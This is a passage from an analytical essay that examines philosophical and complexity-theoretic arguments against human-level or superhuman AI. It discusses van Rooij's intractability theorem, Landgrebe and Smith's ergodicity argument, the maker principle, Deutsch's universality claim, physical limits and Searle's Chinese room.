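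They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". They also argue that building language, perception and reasoning separately would not get around the theorem, because a fast way of making the parts and fitting them together would be a fast way of making the whole, which the theorem rules out.

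This obstacle is practical, but it is much harder to overcome than the price of neurons that Good estimated, because cheaper computers would make little difference to a problem whose demands grow exponentially.

### Arbitrary distributions and human ones

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) argues that van Rooij and colleagues use D to mean two different things. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In their proof, D comes from an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently.

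A learning method that worked very well on human behaviour and failed on everything else would satisfy Dr. Ingenia. But it would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, whose examples are not human behaviour, so no contradiction follows and the proof does not rule the method out. The proof does work if M has to learn "regardless of the distribution", as the appendix to the original paper requires. But then it rules out a method that can learn any efficient function from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s not to expect.

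Human behaviour is highly structured, unlike an arbitrary distribution. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at consist of objects, which consist of parts. Guerzhoy contrasts this with labels generated by a cryptographic hash function, which is designed so that nobody can work backwards from its output. A computer can easily produce examples labelled this way, and no known method can learn from them, but nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar.

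To show that the proof must go wrong somewhere, Guerzhoy applies it to a task that is certainly learnable. The task is to label greyscale images, whose pixels run from 0 for black to 255 for white, as 1 if their average brightness is above 128 and 0 if it is below. For example, an image with four pixels of 200, 180, 90 and 150 has an average of 155, so its label is 1. A program can learn the boundary by calculating the average brightness of each example and setting a threshold between the darkest image labelled 1 and the brightest labelled 0. After a few hundred examples, it will seldom make a mistake.

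The proof does not depend on *b* being something that a person did. If *s* is an image and *b* is its label, the same steps would "prove" that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable. Guerzhoy makes the same point with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks had learned to classify by 2012. The argument therefore proves too much, because it rules out learning tasks that machines can already do.

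The satisfiability problem, or SAT, illustrates the error. It is a logic puzzle in which one looks for a way to make every statement in a list true, where each statement has the form "this is true, or that is, or that is". SAT is NP-hard, but puzzles whose statements all have at most two parts are easy. To show that a given puzzle is hard, one has to examine that puzzle, because a family with hard members can also have easy ones.

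Another problem, which Guerzhoy does not raise, is that van Rooij and colleagues set a low bar. An algorithm passes if it picks plausible human behaviours slightly more often than random choice would. In most situations, a person might sit still and say nothing, so a program that always outputs "do nothing" would beat chance, probably by a wide margin, since a behaviour picked at random would usually be absurd. If D really were the distribution of human behaviour, this one-line program would solve AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues could raise the bar to exclude such programs, but they would need a new proof, because the difficulty in the present one comes entirely from distributions unrelated to human behaviour.

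### The dispute since 2024

Guerzhoy's rebuttal has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. The original paper and a social media post by van Rooij suggest it matters that D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy anticipates this defence and answers that the restriction still allows distributions full of gibberish that no person would produce.

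Van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion in June 2026 in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, where they rely on the theorem and do not respond to Guerzhoy. In a Radboud University press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Van Rooij went further and said that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". The claim in the 2024 paper was mostly about the short run. The theorem supports neither the short-run claim nor the stronger one without the missing step about human behaviour.

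A later paper, Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), adds an argument from evolution. If the Earth is a physical system and human language arose on it through a physical process, then producing creatures with human-level language cannot be intractable, unless P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument does not apply to AI-by-Learning as van Rooij and colleagues define it, because evolution did not work by copying examples of human behaviour. But they make a broader claim in their abstract, that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition" is intractable, and that is hard to reconcile with evolution.

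Even a repaired theorem would not settle whether there could be a Singularity, because AI-by-Learning is about resembling human behaviour. Its definition counts any behaviour outside *B*ₛ as a failure, including instantly multiplying two twenty-digit numbers or designing a computer chip that no engineer would have thought of. Good's intelligence explosion would need machines that do such things.

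### Systems that mathematics cannot capture

Landgrebe and Smith first made their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025), and their October 2026 paper defends it against critics. They divide systems into "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, and "complex systems", which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts. The human organism and the society it lives in are both complex systems.

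Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists more features that the book attributes to complex systems. The elements of a complex system have different roles, as proteins and enzymes do in a cell, and can change roles over time. In a Newtonian system, by contrast, mass and velocity are enough to chart all the interactions. Complex systems also typically involve all four basic forces of physics at once.

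Landgrebe and Smith argue that an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so if nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no computer, however fast, will reproduce what the system does. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the book's reasoning in steps. The brain is a complex system, and the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. Emulation requires a model that predicts the brain's behaviour, and no such model of a complex system is possible. AGI is therefore impossible, and so are machines more intelligent than people.

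### Ergodicity

The formal part of the argument depends on ergodicity. The definition starts with all the states a system could be in, a probability for each set of states, and a rule that moves the system from one state to the next without changing those probabilities. A set of states is invariant if the system never enters or leaves it. The system is ergodic if every invariant set has probability 0 or 1, so the states do not split into separate regions of nonzero probability where the system could be trapped.

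The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system, the average of any measurable quantity over a long enough time equals its average over all the possible states. Watching one history for long enough therefore gives the same average as watching every possible history at once. In a non-ergodic process, the long-run average either does not exist or may differ from the average over all histories, so what an observer sees depends on where the process started and what has happened to it.

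Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In every round, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% per round. But a single player who wins as often as they lose ends every pair of rounds with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they had. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

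A player who starts with $100 and wins 50 rounds out of 100 ends up with about 52 cents. The average over all possible players is about $13,150, because a few extremely lucky players win fortunes. The average is therefore a very poor forecast of how much one player will end up with.

However, the gamble is easy to model. The arithmetic in the last paragraph is enough to predict how both the crowd and the typical player will fare. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this but say the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which in their view lack recurrent patterns. In that case the obstacle to modelling would be the lack of patterns rather than non-ergodicity, since a non-ergodic process can still have recurrent patterns.

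### Is non-ergodic data the same as changing data?

Training a machine learning model reduces its average error on a set of examples. Engineers use that average to estimate the model's error on new cases, and the estimate is reliable only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith treat a non-ergodic process as one whose later distribution differs from its distribution during training. They say that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, and that the two distributions will therefore always differ.

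These are separate properties, as an example not taken from Landgrebe and Smith or from Rapaport shows. Somebody picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, and tosses it forever. The average over all possible histories is 50% heads, but in any single history it is either 20% or 80%. The histories with the first coin form an invariant set with a probability of one half, so the process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition.

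It is also very easy to learn. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After eight heads and two tails, the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. From then on, a learner can predict the tosses about as well as anyone ever could, and the distribution of tosses from that coin never changes.

A change of distribution also doesn't require a non-ergodic process. Suppose an engineer trains a model on tosses of a fair coin and then uses it on a coin that always has a 70% chance of heads. Each coin is ergodic on its own, but the model's forecasts will be wrong until it gets some examples from the second coin.

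Landgrebe and Smith could drop the word "non-ergodic" and say only that the world keeps changing. Much of it does, and models trained on old data do go wrong for this reason. But the argument would then be weaker. They write that when the distribution changes, good results in training provide "no guarantee as to future performance", and the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a model will fail. People also have no guarantee that what they learned last year will work tomorrow, yet they usually cope.

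### Universal approximation and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

Defenders of AGI have appealed to two general results against Landgrebe and Smith. One is the universal approximation theorem, by which a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, provided that it has enough units and their response is not a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what that person does, some network can reproduce it.

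Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem guarantees that good weights exist but not that training will find them. This is correct, and Blum and Rivest's result also suggests it. They add that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded regions, while new situations keep arising outside any region chosen in advance. They also doubt that there is a stable function to approximate, since a person may respond differently to the same remark on different days.

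This last doubt is less serious than it looks. If people's responses depend on their mood and on what was said before, both can be inputs to the function. That makes the function much larger and harder to learn, but not necessarily unstable.

The other result, from physics, is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. It is a physical counterpart to Alonzo Church and Turing's 1936 proposal that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine could not simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer. If the brain is a finite physical system, such a computer could simulate it.

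Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they do not answer that the mind is more than the brain. They call their position "nomological monism" and describe it as a version of strict materialism. They object first that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that modern physics gives only very incomplete models of nature. They also point out that a simulation would have to specify the laws and the exact initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and that nobody can measure all of this.

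This is a good reply to anyone who proposes to copy a brain particle by particle, but it also makes their thesis much narrower. They write that they "do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known", only that people can't get the equations, parameters and initial conditions. So their argument here allows that a computer could be as intelligent as a person if it happened to run the right program. Like van Rooij and colleagues, they argue against the engineering assumption, not the possibility assumption.

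Their third objection is that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But every living person is also a single history of such a system, and no person can predict an open environment either. A simulation that performed as well as the original brain would still be an AGI.

### Must a machine model the brain to match it?

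Rapaport disputes the premise that engineers would have to emulate the brain. In his terms, one system simulates another if it computes the same function, by whatever method, and emulates it if it also uses the same method, perhaps down to the data structures. Two programs that sort the same list by different procedures, for example, simulate each other but don't emulate each other. He says simulation is enough for most AI researchers. They don't even need to match a particular brain, because human intelligence covers a range and a machine only has to fall within it.

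Landgrebe and Smith demand far more than this. They say that inexact predictions are "insufficient" for an AGI that replaces people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers are not perfect, and that a car with fewer serious accidents would be good enough. He adds that every model leaves things out, including people's mental models of the world, and that a mind that left nothing out would be too overwhelmed to act.

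The book also says that any approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". Weather models do deviate this way, so nobody can forecast the rain on a given afternoon months ahead, but they still produce realistic weather, with fronts and storms of the right kinds. Rapaport doesn't make this comparison, but it supports his question of why AGI should require prediction. To hold a conversation, a machine has to say something sensible, which need not be what a particular person would have said.

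Rapaport's other main complaint is about the word "impossible". He distinguishes an "epistemic cannot" (no currently known mathematics can model complex systems) from a "logical cannot" (no mathematics ever could). Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical one, comparing their result to Turing's theorem about whether programs stop, and AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But Turing derived a contradiction, and well-established laws of physics forbid perpetual motion. Landgrebe and Smith have no such contradiction or law. Their evidence is a survey of existing methods, and their wording often reflects this, as in "any known type of mathematical model".

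They consider that mathematics might advance, but answer that this would take a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, and that leading physicists such as Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman had ruled out such a discovery. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He also notes that one of the book's cited authorities, a textbook on complex systems, states that "complex systems are algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

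The argument would also rule out machines that already exist. In the 2026 paper, complex systems include all organisms and "all of inanimate nature". Rapaport observes that the book's examples include steam engines and computers. People built those without a complete mathematical model, so lacking one is not enough to stop engineers.

### Brains and novelty

If the world is too irregular for any model, it is hard to see how brains cope with it. Rapaport raises this problem for language, since people converse even though Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that nobody could collect enough data to train a network to respond properly throughout any conversation. He asks whether people are supposed to have some "mysterious, vitalistic ability" that machines must lack, which Landgrebe and Smith cannot accept because they are materialists.

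They answer in the 2026 paper that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. They do not explain how the brain does it. It is also not obvious that brains are unprepared. A person who deals calmly with a strange situation has decades of experience and a brain that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. A newborn baby has the evolved brain without the experience, and can cope with very few situations.

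If Landgrebe and Smith are right that brains respond to novelty without having modelled it, then coping with novelty doesn't require a mathematical model of it. To show that machines can't cope with novelty, they would have to show that no computer can do what the brain does instead. The simplest way would be to argue that the brain's dynamics are uncomputable, but they allow that a complex system's dynamics may be computable once known.

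Landgrebe and Smith could still argue that nobody will ever find out what the brain does, but engineers may not need to know, since machine learning already produces programs that their makers do not fully understand. Landgrebe and Smith predict that such programs will fail when they meet a sequence of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) that was not in their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any paragraph that a user types is a new sequence. If they mean deeper kinds of novelty, the prediction should be tested on actual machines. They begin to address this by disputing what current benchmark scores show, though they grant that flawed benchmarks do not prove impossibility.

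### What would repair the two proofs

To repair the Ingenia theorem, someone would have to describe enough of the distribution of human behaviour mathematically to show that a fast method of learning from it would solve a problem known to be intractable. Guerzhoy considers one possible approach, which is to argue that some human behaviour might be unlearnable because people can follow algorithms, perhaps even cryptographic hash functions.

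He finds several obstacles. People have limited working memory, so they would need pen and paper. If the examples include their written steps, learning becomes easier. If they don't, the task may be one that nobody cares about. No machine could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but other people can't do it either. The repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. Certain networks learn from photographs quickly because their design suits the structure of images. A proof would have to show that no design could similarly suit the structure of human behaviour.

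Critics of the theorem only have to point out the missing step, as Guerzhoy has done. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. He expects that if a human-level language system ever appears, it will appear before anyone proves it possible.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument needs more repairs. As Rapaport notes, their definition of a complex system nearly includes the claim that nobody can model one. They need a definition that leaves this open, and then a proof that complex systems can't be modelled. The proof would have to cover mathematics that nobody has invented yet, as well as models that training produces without anyone writing them. It would also have to show that a machine needs such a model to match what people do, even though people manage without one.

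Universal approximation and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle are not enough to defend the engineering assumption, because neither provides a way to find the right program. Landgrebe and Smith say that a learning system that remained reliable while its environment kept changing would count against their argument, but they are confident that nobody will build one.

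## Whether anything can be smarter than humans, or than its maker

Some arguments against greater-than-human machine intelligence rest on a general principle that many people find obvious, rather than on a theorem. The oldest is that nobody can make something more intelligent than themselves. If so, people might one day build a machine as clever as they are, but Good's series of ever better designers would end with that machine.

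### What the maker puts in

The principle goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She said the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing called this Lady Lovelace's objection and agreed that her evidence gave her no reason to expect more. But the engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any digital machine, including one that thinks for itself, if such a machine is possible.

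He also considered two later versions of the objection. He answered the claim that a machine never does anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He rejected the claim that a machine never takes us by surprise, saying that machines surprised him all the time because he did his calculations in a hurry. He thought this second claim came from a common mistake among philosophers and mathematicians, which is to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

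Lovelace's remark is about originality, so it supports a limit on machine intelligence only if we also assume that any ability a machine shows must already belong to its maker. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued against this assumption in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), writing that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

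Wiener's evidence was a kind of program that plays checkers. It scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move. From time to time it stops playing, calculates from the record of past games which weights would have best fitted the won games, and resumes with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them, though still clumsy in the endgame, where they kept to a strategy meant for a crowded board.

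Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, disagreed with Wiener in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

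Samuel can't have meant this as the maker principle, though it sounds like it, because a year earlier he had reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. He and Wiener disagreed about whose purposes a machine serves and how much people should fear it, but not about whether it could outplay its author. Samuel had put in the factors and a method for adjusting their weights, but he couldn't have put in the weights that beat him because he didn't know them.

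Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears. In comments he drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called them an "almost paranoid obsession". But he also expected computers to enter many of the domains Wiener had once thought closed to them.

The popular version of the objection persisted after the exchange. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told readers of *Fortune* that a computer has to be told what to do and, in minute detail, how to do it. This fairly describes an ordinary program of the time. A learning program also needs detailed instructions, but they specify how to improve, not how to play well. Creative Computing (1977) described programs that diagnose their own failures and change themselves accordingly, and concluded that it is wrong to suppose a computer can be no more intelligent than its programmer.

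### Makers that are simpler than what they make

The maker principle is false as a universal law. Evolution has no intelligence, yet it produced people. Parents of ordinary ability sometimes have brilliant children, and Einstein surpassed the person who taught him arithmetic. A defender can restrict the principle to deliberate design, since evolution and parents don't design anything and a pupil's ability comes mostly from the pupil's own brain. Even then, the checkers programs are counterexamples for one skill, and they suggest how designers could get around the limit more generally.

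Turing had already proposed something similar. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need about a billion binary digits. Sixty programmers working at his own pace of a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to write it. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it. If it learned badly, the experimenter would alter it and try again. The process would resemble evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

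The method works because judging work is often easier than doing it. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell who won a game, even when both players are far better than they are. The method helps much less with tasks where people can't tell good work from bad, so a defender of the maker principle would do better to focus on those tasks.

In lectures given in 1949 and published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann asked the more basic question of whether a machine can build anything more complicated than itself. He judged an object's complication by how difficult and involved its tasks could be, not by how intricate it looked. He noticed that two opposite answers both seem obvious. Complication should decrease from each machine to the one it builds, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine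 that builds another apparently has to contain both a full description of it and instructions for building it. But living things have descended from far simpler ancestors, so complication can evidently increase.

To resolve this, he imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and muscles. It has three components. *A* builds any machine *X* when it receives a coded description of it, φ(X). *B* copies descriptions. *C* controls the other two: it has *B* copy the description, has *A* build *X* from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the result. If the description is of *A*, *B* and *C* themselves, the machine reproduces. Now let the description include some additional machine, *D*:

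(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

The parent on the left has no *D*, but its offspring has both *D* and the description needed to pass *D* on. Since *D* can be any machine, the offspring may be able to do things that the parent cannot. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while each machine above it can build others more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of elementary parts.

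Von Neumann's construction shows that a simple builder can follow a complicated plan, such as the description of *D*, but it doesn't show where better plans come from. He accepted that a description of a machine is as complex as the machine, so the parent together with its tape is no simpler than its offspring. In evolution, better plans come from random copying errors, most of them harmful, and the survival of the few that help. In the checkers programs, they come from trying out weights.

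Von Neumann also admitted that nobody had yet defined complication properly. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* makes part of the idea precise by giving each entity a "generation rank". It proves that the rank usually falls irreversibly from parent to descendant, and that a threshold exists. But the rank concerns the ability to reproduce, and a bacterium reproduces very well without being intelligent. The threshold refutes the claim that makers must always be more complex than their products, but other evidence is needed to judge how intelligent those products can be.

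### Are humans already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch, whose principle about simulating physical systems came up in the dispute over Landgrebe and Smith, has a different reason for doubting that anything could be fundamentally smarter than people. He thinks humans are already "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, so an AGI would be a person like any other. He still expects AGI to arrive. According to Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch said in a talk that AGI is inevitable but very hard.

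Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues from the theory of computation that the human brain can think anything that an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove. His premises are that all thinking is computation, that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other, and that the brain is such a computer.

In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch discusses the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics, people may be unable to understand some ideas beyond it, however long they try. Deutsch answers that any special piece of brain needed for such ideas would itself be a kind of computer, so engineers could build an artificial version and connect it to a person's neurons, giving that person the missing ability.

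The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, points out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, meaning they had trouble with tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. He asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch says that with so many people the cause can't be hardware. He says it must be software, meaning what they have learned and what they want, which they could in principle change.

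This argument's weak point is the phrase "in principle". A universal computer can run any program only if it has unlimited time and memory. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's inference to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, when a real one may be too slow or too small for the job. If a mind performs 10¹⁵ operations for each second of its thought, a person emulating it with a pencil at one operation per second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of that thought. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues more generally that a big enough limit on quantity is a limit on quality.

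Deutsch tells Patel that apes could probably run a human mind if somebody could make the necessary changes to their neurons, so he thinks the enormous gap between apes and people is mainly a difference in software. But if so, the universality of human hardware doesn't show that no software could be as far above ours as ours is above an ape's. He needs the further claim that there is no higher step once a mind can create explanations. He supports it with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that all knowledge grows by guessing and criticizing the guesses. That may well be true of every possible thinker, but two thinkers who use the same method can still differ in how good their guesses are.

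### A year in 32 seconds

Deutsch's argument would matter less if speed and memory were enough for superhuman performance. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organization. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. Deutsch rejects only quality superintelligence, and only if "better" means more than better informed.

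A mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. In 1981, Samuel credited computers with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain. In 1950, Turing had put the advantage at about a thousand, and at that speed a year of thinking would take just under nine hours. Both men were comparing components, and fast components don't guarantee a fast mind, because a machine might need many more steps to reach the same thought.

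Speed alone would not make every mind superhuman. Vinge asked in his 1993 essay whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years of its own time, would ever arrive at a human insight. His example is a good reason to doubt that speed can replace quality, but Deutsch cannot consistently use it, because he holds that people can understand anything given enough time. On that view, 2,700 years of uninterrupted thought should produce a great deal, and a thousand such minds could divide the work.

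A mind much faster than ours would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on The Technium, that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking, because the answer depends on experiments that nobody has done. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, a one-week experiment would seem to last 19,000 years. Medicine would therefore speed up much less than mathematics or programming. Computer design would fall somewhere in between, because engineers can simulate a chip quickly but need months to manufacture it.

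Deutsch's concession therefore leaves the possibility assumption intact. A machine that did in a day what the best human researchers do in centuries would outperform them, even if they could later understand every step. Deutsch expects people to use the same technology to speed up their own thinking, but a person who thought a million times faster would satisfy the assumption too.

His view counts against one part of the Singularity, the idea that people could never understand what comes after it, because it implies that they could, given time. But Wiener warned that although people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", a fast machine may have finished its task long before they do.

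### If intelligence has no single scale

Kelly argues, more radically, that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician. He expects engineers to create many new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

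*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, develops this idea more carefully. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort and weight them. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, equally plausible model a very different number.

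They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. Image-recognition programs, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to see. In their view, this doesn't prove that the programs lack intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that people do. For the same reason, a high score on an IQ test proves little about a machine's other abilities. They think such uneven systems are much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything.

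There is probably no single scale of intelligence, but some comparisons don't need one. Suppose a machine scores 90 in arithmetic and 70 in drawing, while a person scores 80 and 60. The machine is ahead however much weight each test gets. If its drawing score falls to 50, the person is ahead only when drawing gets more than half the weight. So even without a common scale, everyone should agree on how to rank some pairs of minds, though other pairs can't be ranked.

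To have greater-than-human intelligence, a machine only has to outperform humans on *most* intellectual tasks. We can test this by comparing them on each task, such as by seeing who proves the theorem or whose program runs faster, and then counting the wins. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could object that the count depends on how one divides up the tasks, since a list with fifty kinds of arithmetic would favour a calculator. This dependence makes borderline cases a matter of opinion, but it matters much less for a machine that wins on almost any reasonable list, and Good's intelligence explosion depends on one task in particular, designing better machines.

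Kelly's comparison with physical strength undermines his argument. He observes that machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but that no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This is true, but it didn't prevent the industrial revolution. He also says that a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist, because engineers always face trade-offs. But a general machine only has to beat people, not specialized machines, and people face trade-offs too, such as a brain limited by the size of the skull. Kelly's list of possible minds also includes one "capable of creating a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind", which is hard to make sense of if no mind can be greater than another.

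### What physics allows

Kelly also asks why people assume that the limit of intelligence is far above us: "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He points out that everything physical that science knows of is finite, including speed and temperature. This is a good argument against infinite intelligence, but it counts against greater-than-human intelligence only if the limit is near the human level, and physics gives some reason to think it isn't.

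In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 K, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough to erase roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at the minimum energy per bit. For a rough calculation in his lectures, von Neumann assumed ten billion neurons that each fire ten times a second, or 10¹¹ firings a second. At 20 watts, each firing would use about 70 billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

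A firing does more than erase one bit, so this exaggerates the gap. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith looked at several ways of estimating the brain's computation. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. At that rate, 20 watts would be enough for about seven million erasures per operation. The estimates are very uncertain, but they would have to be too low by several orders of magnitude for the brain to be close to the limit.

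A machine can also use far more power than a brain. A brain runs on 20 watts, and a 20-megawatt data centre uses a million times as much. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased less could do more with the same energy. Von Neumann noted that vacuum tubes and neurons both used far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. According to a summary of his fourth lecture, he thought the need for reliability explained their large difference in size better than physics did.

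Approaching these limits may still be too expensive. Kelly argues that a machine would have to run on something like living tissue to think much like a human at a useful speed, and that growing such tissue would cost more than having a baby. This repeats Bowden's older objection, and it applies at most to machines that think like people.

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a more technical argument in his December 2025 essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen". He says that computation is physical, and that moving data between memory and processors uses much of the resources it requires. He argues that nearly all the large improvements possible in graphics chips, which run most AI, have already been made, and that steady progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources. If each new gain takes ten times as much computing as the one before, the sixth will take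 a million times as much as the most recent one did, and no economy could pay for many more after that.

This is a serious argument about resources, but it depends on present chips and methods. The brain shows that 20 watts is enough for human-level intelligence, so a machine that needs a power station to do the same work uses far more power than the work requires. To establish a permanent limit rather than a forecast, Dettmers would have to show that no other hardware or learning method could come close to the brain's efficiency. To rule out greater-than-human intelligence, he would also have to show that nothing could outperform the brain even with a million times as much power.

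## Thought experiments about understanding and consciousness

Searle, the other critic whom Vinge cited without answering, was willing to assume that computers would one day do everything their admirers predicted. He objected that they would do it without understanding anything, but this lack of understanding may not prevent a Singularity.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) starts from a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, readers will infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle had no objection to using such programs as tools for studying the mind, which he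 called "weak AI". He rejected "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand it.

Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the rules a "program" and the symbols he hands back "answers".

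Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning in three steps. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. The reason, according to Searle, is that a program has only syntax (rules for manipulating symbols), which doesn't provide semantics (what the symbols mean).

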